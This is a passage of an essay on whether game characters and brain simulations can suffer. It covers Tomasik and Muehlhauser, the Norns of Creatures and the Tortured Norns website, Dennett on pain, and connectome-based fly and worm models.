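In his essay, Tomasik observes that people tend to stop seeing a mind in a system once they understand it, and that a large, messy program can seem mysterious enough to have one. But he warns that a longer program isn't necessarily more sophisticated. The strategy game Rome 2 has about three million lines of code, but usually only a tiny fraction of a game's code controls its characters. A programmer who loses track of how a character works has one less reason to be confident that it feels nothing, but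 that isn't evidence that it feels something.

In October 2017 Muehlhauser published a first attempt at the kind of match he had in mind. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* describes a program by Buck Shlegeris that reproduces some of the puzzling judgments people make about experience. The program stores each colour it "experiences" as a number from 0 to 255, but the part that answers questions can use only the differences between the numbers. It can therefore say whether one colour is more like a second or a third, but not what the colour is, much as people struggle to describe how red looks. It also concludes that it cannot be mistaken about its own experiences. Muehlhauser still didn't think the program was close to being a moral patient, and he dropped the project, partly because it needed much more work than he had hoped.

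### Whether a difference of degree means more than zero

Muehlhauser and Tomasik both think that minds are physical, that the right kind of program could be conscious, and that consciousness has no sharp boundary. Yet Tomasik sees a trace of sentience in present-day game characters, while Muehlhauser considers successive versions of the Hero and sees none. They disagree about whether having crude versions of the processes behind sentience makes a character slightly sentient.

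That reasoning works for some properties and not for others. A tenth of a pile of sand has a tenth of the pile's weight, but a tenth of a car engine's parts produce no power. An NPC with a goal and a health score might be like the sand or like the engine parts, and we can't tell which just from knowing that an animal is more complex.

The lack of a sharp boundary around consciousness doesn't settle whether game characters are slightly conscious. Muehlhauser compares consciousness to life, which also has fuzzy edges. Biologists can disagree about whether a virus is alive without concluding that a brick is slightly alive.

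Some evidence about the brain fits the engine comparison better. In a footnote, Tomasik cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who describes a fairly abrupt threshold for becoming aware of a stimulus. A gradual increase in the input can cross that threshold and suddenly produce awareness, as feedback between neurons sets off an avalanche of activity and the information becomes available throughout the brain. Tomasik would answer that unconscious processing also affects what a person does and may matter too, but the example of Muehlhauser's ankle makes that hard to accept for pain.

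Someone can also reject the idea that consciousness is mysterious without finding traces of it everywhere. Illusionists, including Muehlhauser, believe that the special inner quality people attribute to experience doesn't exist. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that they still distinguish unconscious processing from processing that comes with an impression of experience. They can therefore consistently say that everything in a Goomba is unconscious.

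Tomasik's defence is different because he doesn't believe there is a hidden fact about exactly how sentient a character is. He thinks people decide how much consciousness to see in a physical process, and that science and logic don't fully determine how far their sympathy should extend. This makes his view hard to refute, but it also weakens the conclusion. If the matter is partly a decision, someone who loves dogs and decides to see no consciousness in a Goomba has not made a mistake. Tomasik can point out similarities between dogs and Goombas, but he can't accuse that person of inconsistency.

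The argument therefore gives a reason not to be absolutely certain that NPCs deserve zero concern, since Tomasik might be right about how sentience works, but it doesn't establish that they deserve more. Muehlhauser reasons similarly about AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. He can largely trace what it does, and he sees nothing that looks conscious to him. But he puts the probability that it is conscious at "less than 5%" rather than zero, because many scholars hold theories that seem to imply that it is.

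A small chance that a character suffers is different from a certainty that it suffers slightly. Better theories of consciousness could reduce the chance almost to zero. But if Tomasik is right, the slight suffering is already present in simple processes that everyone can see.

Another position, expressed in the title of *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, is that today's machines have moral status but nobody needs to act on it for now. Whether we can safely ignore tiny interests depends partly on how they add up.

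### Adding up tiny amounts

Suppose each character does have a tiny moral weight. Many people believe that no number of pinpricks could be as bad as one person's torture. They might express this with a threshold of intensity below which pains don't count towards the total. Tomasik is unsure whether to accept a threshold, but he argues that even people who accept one should count the suffering of NPCs.

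He gives each being, i, a weight wᵢ that reflects its complexity and a score Sᵢ for how much it suffers by its own standards. T is the threshold, and the sign Σ means adding up the results for all the beings. Tomasik prefers to apply the threshold before the weight:

total = Σ wᵢ × (Sᵢ if Sᵢ > T, otherwise 0)

He rejects the method that applies the weight before the threshold:

total = Σ (wᵢ × Sᵢ if wᵢ × Sᵢ > T, otherwise 0)

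For example, 1,000 game soldiers might each have a weight of 0.0001 and a suffering score of 90, with the threshold set at 10.

| | Threshold before weighting | Threshold after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Number compared with 10 | 90, which passes | 0.0001 × 90 = 0.009, which fails |
| Value for each soldier | 0.0001 × 90 = 0.009 | 0 |
| Total for 1,000 soldiers | 9 | 0 |

A person with a weight of 1 and the same suffering score would count for 90, ten times as much as the soldiers together. Ten thousand soldiers would count for as much as the person. If the threshold comes after weighting, even a billion soldiers count for nothing.

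Applying the threshold after weighting makes sense if all suffering lies on a single scale and simple beings feel less of it. A soldier's death would then be less intense for the soldier than a pinprick is for a person. Applying the threshold before weighting assumes that there is no common scale. On that view, the soldier's suffering is extreme for the soldier, and its low weight reflects how little we choose to care about such a simple mind.

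Tomasik defends his method with a comment from a reader, who asked whether bees see much duller colours than people do. Tomasik thinks they don't, and that a bee's brain just does less with what the bee sees. Similarly, he thinks a simpler creature's pain is less rich but not necessarily less intense. He also imagines a future mind with far greater emotional depth than ours. If our agony were only a pinprick by comparison, no number of people in agony for years could outweigh five seconds of that mind's agony, which few people would accept.

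These are good reasons not to treat a simple animal's pain as faint, but they don't explain why a game soldier should score 90. Tomasik says that a character would trade almost anything to avoid being shot if it were smart enough to consider the trade. But that would be a different character, and the actual program may have no way to compare being shot with anything else. The rat in Orkin's example has two goals, neither of which is staying alive. If its suffering score is 0, both methods give a total of 0, however many rats there are.

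The calculation also requires counting the characters, which is hard because many of them may share one set of functions for behaviour, another for physics and another for graphics. A critic of the essay argued that the characters' deaths are meaningless because a single entity runs them all. Tomasik replied that animals are also parts of one world, and that being part of something larger doesn't make a creature unimportant. He points out that slime moulds are also hard to divide into individuals.

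The reply shows that unclear boundaries don't rule out a sentient being, but the total still depends on where the boundaries are. If there are 1,000 soldiers, they count for 9 in total. If they are one being with the same small weight and suffering score as a single soldier, the total is 0.009. SimCity makes the problem worse. Tomasik suggests that an individual citizen in the 2013 version may be not much more complicated than a water molecule moving through a tree, while the city as a whole might be a tiny bit sentient, since it has a level of happiness and alerts the player when buildings catch fire. He has no good proposal for how to count a larger system and its parts when both might be conscious.

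### Below the insects

Even with the method that favours game characters, Tomasik ranks current NPCs far below insects, whose brains he considers orders of magnitude more sophisticated. He thinks NPCs may be comparable to plants, which also respond to their surroundings in mostly fixed ways. Some NPCs are arguably more intelligent than plants because they can search for routes, although slime moulds can also find shortest paths. He adds that game characters suffer so much violence that they may matter many times more per second than a small plant. A few very elaborate characters, he suggests, might approach the simplest insects.

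People who care about animals because animals can suffer may not find the comparison with plants persuasive, since most of them see nothing wrong with mowing a lawn. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued that plants have moral standing because every living thing has a good of its own, which people can promote or damage whether or not it feels anything. He left open whether machines also have a good of their own.

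Muehlhauser also puts insects ahead of a game-playing program, though he estimates probabilities instead of ranking beings by importance. He gives fruit flies a 10% chance of being conscious and a 25% chance of having a kind of consciousness he would care about morally. He gives rainbow trout 60% and 70%, and AlphaGo less than 5% on both. He calls such numbers "made-up" and says they are hard to justify.

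NPCs are also too few to make up for their low rank. Games mostly run them while people are playing, at about the same pace as the players, and each game has only a few intelligent ones at a time. If simple programs ever became a serious moral problem through sheer numbers, Tomasik thinks the cause would more likely be a process run in bulk at enormous speed, with no screams or blood to draw attention to it. He would give a game character more weight if it adapted, responded to rewards and injuries, and had more of the processes that make up emotion in animals.

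## The virtual pets of Creatures, with simulated brains and chemistry

The game Creatures, released in 1996, had several of those features years before Tomasik wrote. The player raises small furry animals called Norns, which hatch from eggs, learn, breed, grow old and die. Zucconi (2020) notes in *The AI of Creatures* that people often call the game an artificial life simulator, meaning it tries to reproduce the workings of living things in software. It had sold 600,000 copies by 1998, according to Times Higher Education.

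Its designer, Steve Grand, a self-taught biologist, wanted to build a real ecosystem inside a computer and present it as a game. He asked Dave Cliff, an expert on artificial life at the University of Sussex, to evaluate the result, and Cliff was so impressed that he joined the project. *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) then described how a Norn works in enough detail that readers don't have to guess what happens between its being hit and its crying out, as they do with the worms in Worms Armageddon.

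### Genes, chemicals and 1,000 neurons

A Norn has about 320 genes, which it inherits from both parents with occasional copying errors. Some genes set its appearance, but most specify internal features, such as its brain regions and the chemical reactions in its body. Some switch on only later in life, for example at puberty.

Each chemical consists of a numerical label from 0 to 255 and a concentration, and its only properties are the reactions that the genes give it. Some chemicals represent drives, such as hunger or the drive to avoid pain, and a higher concentration means a stronger drive. Events in the world release other chemicals that raise or lower these drives. For example, a shower might make a Norn less tired but more sleepy.

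The brain has about 1,000 neurons, grouped into nine lobes, with roughly 5,000 connections between neurons. Each neuron's state is a number that changes with the signals it receives and then drifts back towards a resting level. Grand and colleagues say that a world with ten Norns has to process some 20,000 neurons a second, so each brain updates about twice a second.

Three of the lobes are mainly responsible for choosing what the Norn does. The perception lobe gathers about 128 inputs, which are much cruder than what an eye supplies. When a ball is in the Norn's line of sight, for example, the program just switches on a neuron that stands for balls. Next, each of the 640 neurons in the concept lobe responds to a combination of up to four inputs, such as seeing food while hungry. The 128 inputs allow about 11 million such combinations, far more than 640 neurons can cover, so the neurons keep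 the ones that prove useful and replace the rest. Finally, the decision lobe has 16 neurons, one for each action a Norn can take, such as "walk west" or "activate it", where "it" is whatever the Norn is looking at. The Norn carries out the action whose neuron is firing most strongly.

### What one slap does

Suppose a player wants a Norn to stop pressing a lift button. The player slaps the Norn just after it presses the button, using the mouse pointer, which looks like a human hand. The Norn cries out, much as a worm in the game Worms yelps when a grenade lands.

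In the Norn, though, the slap also releases a chemical that raises a drive. Grand and colleagues don't say which drive, but the drive to avoid pain is the obvious candidate. The chemical then reacts like this:

drive raiser → drive + Punishment

The slap raises the drive, and a chemical called Punishment appears. It acts only on connections into the decision lobe that are sensitive to it at the time. A connection becomes sensitive when it carries a signal to a decision neuron that is firing, and the sensitivity then fades. The program can therefore link the slap to the button and not to something the Norn did long before. A player who slaps too late may punish the Norn for whatever it has started doing since.

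Some connections raise a decision neuron's number and others lower it. Punishment strengthens the ones that lower it. In a made-up example, connections raise "activate it" by 90 and lower it by 30, for a score of 60, while the next best action, "walk west", scores 48. A slap strengthens the lowering connections by 25, which reduces "activate it" to 35, so the Norn walks west instead.

The effect partly wears off, because each connection has both a short-term and a long-term strength. The slap changes the short-term strength at once. Afterwards the two strengths move towards each other, the long-term one more slowly. If the short-term strength moves four times as fast, three slaps have these results:

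| | Downward pull just after the slap | Score for pressing | Downward pull once it settles | Score for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slap | 55 | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| Second slap | 60 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Third slap | 65 | 25 | 45 | 45 |

After the first two slaps, the Norn goes back to the button as soon as the effect settles, because 55 and 50 are both higher than 48. After the third slap, it leaves the button alone. Grand and colleagues wanted a bad experience to deter a creature immediately but not permanently, since the same situation might turn out better next time.

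A Norn can also apply the lesson to things it has never met, because some of its concept neurons respond to single features. Grand and colleagues imagine a creature facing a big green thing with staring eyes. It has never seen one before, but it has had bad experiences kissing things with staring eyes and hitting big green things, so it tries something else.

### How the Norn compares with a crab

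The slap would teach the Norn to avoid the lift button even if the Norn made no sound. The programmers wrote a rule for learning, not a rule about lift buttons, and the avoidance comes from that rule and from what has happened to this Norn. The avoidance is therefore better evidence of an inner process than the limp an animator gives a wounded wolf.

Of the eight criteria from Birch's team, the one about learning fits a Norn best. A Norn learns new ways of avoiding slaps, and does more than get used to them. It also partly meets the criterion about weighing harm against reward in a common currency. In a Norn, that currency is almost literal, because every rise in a drive produces Punishment and every fall produces Reward:

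drive reducer + drive → Reward

Food brings a Reward only if it reduces hunger, so Norns learn to eat when they are hungry and not when they are full. The perception and concept lobes also combine information from different senses, which is at least a crude version of what the criterion about brain regions requires.

Norns match other signs of pain less well. The slap sends its signal directly, without any damage receptor in the skin, and leaves no wound in a particular place for the Norn to tend. Seeking pain relief is compelling evidence of pain in a crab. Under the learning rule, a Norn in pain should learn to use any object that lowers its pain drive, and it should learn nothing from the object when it isn't in pain. But Grand and colleagues don't report that any Norn did this.

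Even where a Norn meets a criterion, this counts for less than it would in a crab. A crab that learns to avoid shocks has a nervous system that does many other things, and its learning is evidence of them, whereas a Norn's brain has little besides the learning rule. Grand and colleagues themselves call the brain model unambitious and "primitively Behaviorist", meaning that it learns only by linking situations and actions to reward and punishment.

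The makers of Creatures wanted behaviour lifelike enough to satisfy the public. They saw Norns that seemed to cooperate in playing with a ball, and others that seemed to chase each other out of unrequited love. But they admitted it was very hard to tell how much of this was genuine and how much came from people's tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.

### The Tortured Norns website

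Most players treated their Norns kindly. How We Get To Next's *Robots vs Animals* describes some who researched cures for virtual diseases and set up adoption agencies. Then someone calling himself NornAbuse posted on the game's newsgroup that he loved to beat his Norns for no reason. Another player, who called himself AntiNorn, saw that the post was meant to provoke people and wondered how they would react to a real website about abusing Norns.

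AntiNorn, a man in his late twenties serving in the US Navy, put up a website called Tortured Norns. He beat Norns from the moment they hatched, starved them and handed them over to Grendels, the game's hostile species. He posted pictures of the results and copies of the Norns for other people to download. The first of these Norns was called Slave, according to the Creatures Wiki, a fan encyclopedia. Mark Frauenfelder interviewed AntiNorn for Wired in 1998, and The Magnet's *The Norn Torturer* reprints the interview.

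AntiNorn received death threats almost at once. One writer described in detail how he would chain AntiNorn up, beat him, inject him with painful chemicals and starve him, so that AntiNorn would know how the "innocent defenseless norns feel". The writer thought that Norns could suffer, or at least wrote as if they could.

A player known as Eagle Woman had a different complaint. She collected about 60 signatures on a petition to remove the site from a webring, a set of linked fan sites, because children who followed the links would come across it. She called this emotional child abuse. Removing the link would have fully met her objection, even if AntiNorn kept beating Norns on his own computer. Other players may have found it vile that anyone would enjoy beating Norns, which is an objection to his character and doesn't depend on Norns having feelings.

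The motives of the players who downloaded the tortured Norns, nursed them back to health and offered them to others are harder to determine. Some may have pitied the Norns. Others may have enjoyed the challenge, since rehabilitating a badly damaged Norn took skill, and AntiNorn said he liked to give bored breeders a challenge. If these players believed that Norns suffer, their rescues were an odd way to help. Unlike adopting an abused dog, which removes it from its abuser, downloading a Norn created another one in a miserable condition and left the original with AntiNorn.

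AntiNorn's defence was mostly about the other players. He said that the community had grown stagnant, with 95 percent of its websites devoted to cute things, and that it was fascinating to be the bad guy. He also said that many supposedly loving players had turned out to be vindictive and hateful, and that it disturbed him that most of the threats came from children aged 12 to 16. These points may be fair, but they would not excuse him if Norns could suffer. His defence depends on Norns feeling nothing, which he seems to have taken for granted, since he accused his critics of lacking a firm grip on reality.

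If that assumption is false and beating a Norn all day hurts it, his critics should also worry about milder punishment, such as the three slaps at the lift. Players are meant to slap Norns that misbehave, and the Creatures Wiki notes that some people see only a difference of degree between torture and discipline.

Grand had expected players like AntiNorn. In early notes for the game, he imagined a pet that a father would want to teach football, a granny would want to dress up, and a thoroughly nasty person would want to butcher. According to the Creatures Wiki, he wrote in his first book that he was pleased to see the Tortured Norns site, and he connected this with the influence he hoped Creatures would have on people's lives. He may have been thinking of a prediction in the 1996 paper, where he and his colleagues wrote that the game would make many users wonder what it takes for software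 to be alive. The public quarrel about torturing Norns led people to argue over a very similar question.

### Whether a variable called "pain" is pain

A player who believed that Norns suffer could point to their drive to avoid pain. The drive's name doesn't prove that they suffer, just as calling a number "my_pain" proved nothing in Muehlhauser's example. But unlike that number, the drive affects what the Norn learns and does, and the question is whether those effects could ever amount to pain.

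The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance Tomasik uses, tried to answer this by working out how to build a machine that feels pain. *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (Dennett, 1978) starts with a program that only describes things. In the version in *Brainstorms* (1981), the user types that an anvil has fallen two feet onto someone's left foot, and the program prints that the person hops about and screams. When a sceptic complains that this leaves out the pain, Dennett adds internal effects, such as a faster heartbeat and a new memory, and then a vivid description of the pain itself, from a dull pressure to stabbing anguish. The sceptic replies that nothing painful is happening inside the computer.

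Dennett agrees that a simulation of pain doesn't produce pain, but says that this was never the aim. A computer simulation of a hurricane is a theory that makes predictions, and nobody expects to get wet from it. He therefore imagines using the program to control a robot. When someone drops a plastic token for an anvil into a slot marked "thumb", the robot shakes, sheds a tear and complains about its thumb, while a light labelled "dull throb" blinks. The sceptic objects that labelling the light a throb doesn't make it one.

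Dennett looks for what is missing by drawing a flow chart of what pain does in people. Signals from the injury take one path through the older parts of the brain, which makes the pain unpleasant, and another to the cortex, which determines where the pain is and what it is like. Both paths affect memory, belief, desire and action. The chart explains many strange facts about pain, but none of its boxes is labelled "pain". Dennett considers adding one and suggests it might contain two little men, one of whom beats the other with chains whenever a light comes on, but even then the pain would belong to the beaten man and not to the person.

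Dennett then points out that the connections on the chart can fail, and that ordinary ideas about pain break down when they do. Patients who take morphine after a pain has begun often report that it is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. Either they have an intense pain that isn't awful, or they are mistaken about being in pain, and ordinary ideas about pain rule out both. People also say both that a drug stops pain and that it makes a patient insensible to pain, as if the pain were still there with nobody feeling it. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes two conflicting strands in the everyday idea of pain. Dennett concludes that our beliefs about pain contradict one another, so no theory, and no computer based on one, can satisfy them all.

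The Norns illustrate his point clearly because their genes set their chemical reactions. A mutation could remove Punishment from the reaction that a slap sets off. A slap would still raise the mutant's pain drive, but the mutant would no longer learn to avoid anything from it. Asking whether this Norn is in pain raises the same problem as asking about the patient on morphine, and studying the program more closely wouldn't solve it.

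But this can't be a reason to think that computers in particular feel nothing, because a human brain can't satisfy contradictory demands either, and people still have toothaches. Dennett's essay shows that "Is it pain?" is a bad question to ask about unusual cases, but it doesn't rule out that something bad happens in them.

A functionalist can reply that we should ask which of pain's effects matter morally, rather than look for something that fits everything people say about pain. After taking morphine, some patients still report pain but no longer mind it. Doctors give it anyway, because minding the pain was what made it bad. So the question about a Norn is whether anything in it amounts to minding being slapped.

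Slapping a Norn has some of the effects by which functionalists define pain, since the Norn learns from the slap and its drives influence what it does next. But pain should also take over attention. A Norn selects which object to look at by the strength and frequency of the signals from the objects around it, and Grand and colleagues describe no way for pain to interrupt this. So even by the functionalist's standard, a Norn has only a small part of what pain does in an animal. That is more than the cartoon worm has, but probably not enough for a slap to feel bad.

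More elaborate programs could have the missing parts, and some functionalists think nothing else would be needed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott considers whether a computer could make all the sensory distinctions a person makes and yet experience nothing. He argues that any intelligent robot would need something very much like consciousness, and that this is exactly what we mean by human consciousness. His argument doesn't apply to the Norn, which is far less intelligent than such a robot.

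Some imitations are real instances of what they imitate, and others are not. Dennett's examples are artificial respiration, which is real respiration, and artificial flowers, which are not real flowers. A Norn contains both kinds of imitation. It digests no real starch, because its starch is only a number, but it really does learn, because its later behaviour changes with experience. People who think that no simulation could suffer may argue that simulated pain hurts nobody, just as the rain in a simulated hurricane wets nobody. That argument works only if pain is more like digestion than like learning, which is the point in dispute.

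A Norn has no body outside the computer, but this may matter less than it seems. Dennett later wrote about Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with real arms and hands and with sensors for "pain", a word he put in scare-quotes "for the squeamish". Real objects could harm Cog, but they can't touch a Norn. In a footnote to the 1978 essay, however, he discusses a program by Terry Winograd that moves blocks around in a world that exists only inside the computer. He asks whether the program is doing something or merely describing it, and thinks the line between the two is less clear than it looks. The same question applies to a Norn at the lift.

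Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, argues that running a program could not be enough for any experience. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Bishop claims that even a rock goes through all the steps that a given program takes on a given input, if we use a suitable scheme to match the rock's physical states to those steps. If those steps were enough for pain, rocks would be in pain too.

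The usual answer to the objection that a rock's states can also be matched to a Norn's is that the Norn would have behaved differently if the player had slapped it at another moment, and the rock would not. That answer is awkward for anyone who accepts that a man's arm still hurts when a surgeon has fixed his brain's response in advance, because his brain would not have responded differently either. A better answer is that somebody must work out the Norn's states before matching the rock's states to them, for instance by running the Norn on a computer. The rock plays no part in producing the Norn's states, whereas in the computer each state causes the next.

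### What Grand has claimed about his creatures

Grand has been more willing to say that Norns are alive than that they feel. In 1996, he and his colleagues wrote that someone could plausibly argue that Norns were alive, since they kept up their energy, learned and reproduced, but said they were not making that claim themselves. By 2000 he was less cautious. Stanford University's web page on the game, *Creatures*, quotes him telling New Scientist that any self-reproducing or metabolic system counts as alive and that he was therefore "happy to call them alive". In one article, he playfully described putting tiny brains into the heads of defenceless little souls and then killing them.

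Even if Grand is right, his reason doesn't bear on suffering, since grass also reproduces and has a metabolism. The biologist Richard Dawkins came closer to the question of experience when he called Norns "quasi-conscious little pets" (quoted in The Magnet), but "quasi" leaves open whether he thought they had any experience at all.

Grand is still making artificial life. After Creatures he worked on a project called Grandroids, and his current game is Phantasia, which does not seem to have come out yet. A reader commenting on Phantasia's *Quick update thingy* mentions that Grand intends to develop it more publicly than Grandroids. In *Ooh, apparently I'm still alive!*, an undated post on the game's website, Grand explains that he missed a newspaper's attempt to contact him because he was busy working as a game developer.

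## Simulated nervous systems of the roundworm and the fruit fly

Grand and his colleagues invented the brain of a Norn, but other researchers copy the brains of living animals, which brings the zebrafish thrashing on a virtual hook a little closer to reality. Much of this work concerns the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and the fruit fly, which has well over 100,000. The copies began as laboratory tools, but in September 2026 a programmer connected a simulated fly brain to the shooter Doom and stimulated two of its cells whenever it took damage in the game.

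### From a wiring map to a moving body

The work starts with a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains how researchers make one. They set the brain in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre through thousands of slices, and people correct its mistakes, such as merging two neurons into one. Machine learning then estimates from the images which chemical each synapse (a contact between neurons) uses to pass on signals. The map of a female fly's brain that researchers finished in 2024 contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

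A connectome shows which neurons touch and how often. It doesn't show how strong a signal passes at each contact, how learning changes the contact, or what happens when a hormone-like chemical washes through the brain. To make the map run, researchers have to add rules. Philip Shiu and his colleagues did this for the fly in 2024 by treating each neuron as a leaky bucket, which collects input, slowly loses it, and fires and empties when it is full enough. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, give the equations:

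20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

5 × dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it has recently received and t is the time in milliseconds. When v rises above −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. The spike reaches the next neuron 1.8 milliseconds later and changes that neuron's g:

change in g = s × n × 0.275

The number of synapses in the connection is n, and s is +1 if the connection excites the next neuron and −1 if it inhibits it.

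Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through an excitatory connection of 100 synapses. Its g jumps by 27.5, and its voltage rises by about 4.3 millivolts over the next nine milliseconds, then falls back. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it does not fire. Two such spikes arriving together would raise the voltage by about 8.7 millivolts, and the neuron would fire. An inhibitory spike of the same size arriving with them would cancel one of them and prevent the neuron from firing.

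Only n comes directly from the microscope images. The sign is predicted from those images, and every neuron has the same threshold and leak because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Shiu's team used a single value, 0.275, for the whole brain, chosen so that tasting sugar would make the model fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with.

The brain then needs a body. Several groups use NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that its makers modelled on an X-ray scan of a real one. A physics program calculates how its legs push against the ground. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a brain and a body of this kind work together:

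1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The program works out how activity spreads through the brain.
3. The firing of certain output neurons determines what the body does.
4. The body's movement changes what the senses receive, and the cycle begins again.

Eon's fly goes through this cycle every 15 milliseconds.

### Roundworms that crawl

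The OpenWorm project has been trying to build a detailed simulation of the roundworm since 2011. One of its long-term goals was to reproduce the wild worm's behaviour in a variety of environments (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, *The OpenWorm Project*, 2015). By 2018 the project had one program, c302, to simulate the nerves and muscles, and another, Sibernetic, to simulate the body, which it treats as a mass of particles in fluid or gel.

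*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes how c302 and Sibernetic worked together. The neurons' activity was set by hand. c302 used it to calculate the calcium level in each muscle, and Sibernetic turned the calcium level into a contraction that bent the body. The team planned to send signals from the skin back to the neurons but had not yet done so. Pricking the simulated worm would have pushed some particles aside without affecting any neurons, so it lacked even nociception.

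The worm's wiring was the best-measured part. Models of its ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, were mostly guesses, because researchers had recordings for only a small minority of the channels and had to base the rest on similar ones in other species. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) add in *c302* that nobody had determined how much detail a model needs to reproduce the worm's behaviour. Even in real worms, researchers had not yet explained how the 302 neurons produce crawling and swimming.

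Later models added feedback to the nervous system. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) simulated 279 neurons and let forces on the body alter their activity. Their worm made movements typical of a real one. In December 2024 Lei Ma's team at Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center published BAAIWorm, which links a worm's brain and body to its surroundings. It has only 136 neurons but models each in more detail. According to a passage from the paper, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), the network at first had an accurate structure but no realistic activity, so the team had to tune it. Zhao and colleagues report that the finished worm zigzags towards things that attract it, as real worms do. This matches one behaviour well but doesn't show how the model would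 respond to harm.

### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to wipe imaginary dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon said that no copied brain had previously produced several behaviours in a virtual body.

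Much of what the video shows did not come from the copied brain. Eon combined Shiu's model with the NeuroMechFly body and with controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly. The brain steers these controllers through a handful of output neurons, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 running from its brain to the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The company chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body, and it calls the fly's visual activity "decorative" because that activity hardly influences the behaviour. The simulation also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, which changes how a real fly reacts to sugar.

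Eon's announcement, which Human Progress quotes, also said that Shiu's brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. His team had used the model to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and tests on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. The 95% figure doesn't mean that the model does 95% of what a fly does.

Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, doubted that the wiring mattered. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network joined to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) connected the roundworm's connectome to the fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, which turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Although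 roundworms have no legs, the creature walked very much like a fly. The researchers called this result "biologically meaningless".

Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". The sphinx is a reason for caution in treating the fly's behavior as evidence that it could suffer. The sphinx's trained network made the worm's brain look like a fly's, much as engineers made the robotic patients look as if they were in pain. Lifelike walking or grooming therefore doesn't show that a simulation has the processes that produce those behaviors in a real fly.

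### A fly that nobody trained

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by building their simulation without any training. They used a connectome of 172,433 neurons covering the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, and kept all of Shiu's settings. They connected it to NeuroMechFly with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs.

Before giving the network a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways whose function in the living fly was already known. Seven worked as they should. Sugar activated the neuron that extends the proboscis, for example, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it. Some failures had clear causes. An approaching object made the fly's escape neuron fire, but the signal never reached the muscle for jumping, because in a real fly it crosses an electrical connection that the connectome doesn't include.

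In the body, the fly had to find 32 sources of smell spread over nine arenas with walls in the way. The team also shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, which tests Turaga's objection directly. In another version they disabled the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about smells. These are the averages for 20 flies:

| Version of the fly | Sources reached out of 32 | Share |
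|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 | 18% |
| No mushroom body | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 | 7% |

The measured wiring mattered, and so did the senses. When the team replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction and ignored what the fly sensed, the fly reached only 2% of the sources.

The network contributed less to the fly's behaviour than these scores suggest, though. One of the hand-written rules compares the smell on the fly's left and right and turns the fly. The network supplies a number that determines whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how strongly. Minnick and colleagues call this number "valence", by which they mean the balance between two groups of neurons, one for approach and one for avoidance. It doesn't show whether anything feels good or bad to the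 fly.

The team also made the simulated flies avoid a smell by applying a punishment signal while they were smelling it, which weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body. Before training, all 20 flies reached the source of the smell, and afterwards none did. But the flies avoided the smell just as well if they had received the signal without smelling anything, so the result does not show the kind of learning that Birch's team counted as evidence of pain in crabs. About two thirds of the model's memory cells were firing all the time, so the punishment affected them whether or not there was a smell. In a real fly, only 5 to 10% of these cells respond to an odour.

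The simulated flies learned properly only after the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. Then all 20 flies that received the signal alone still went to the smell, and the 20 that received the signal and the smell together avoided the smell. But the researchers imposed the signal from outside, so it didn't come from an injury that the fly had detected. The model's dopamine neurons, which would deliver the signal in a living fly, played no part.

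Minnick and colleagues list other omissions, including activity that arises without a stimulus and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. A newer paper, *The cyborg fly* (2026), uses this connectome and one from a male fly. Its subtitle describes a similarly mixed result: "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

### The fly that plays Doom

On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* that Google and Janelia had completely mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Within days, people had made simulated flies park cars, dance to the Village People and play video games.

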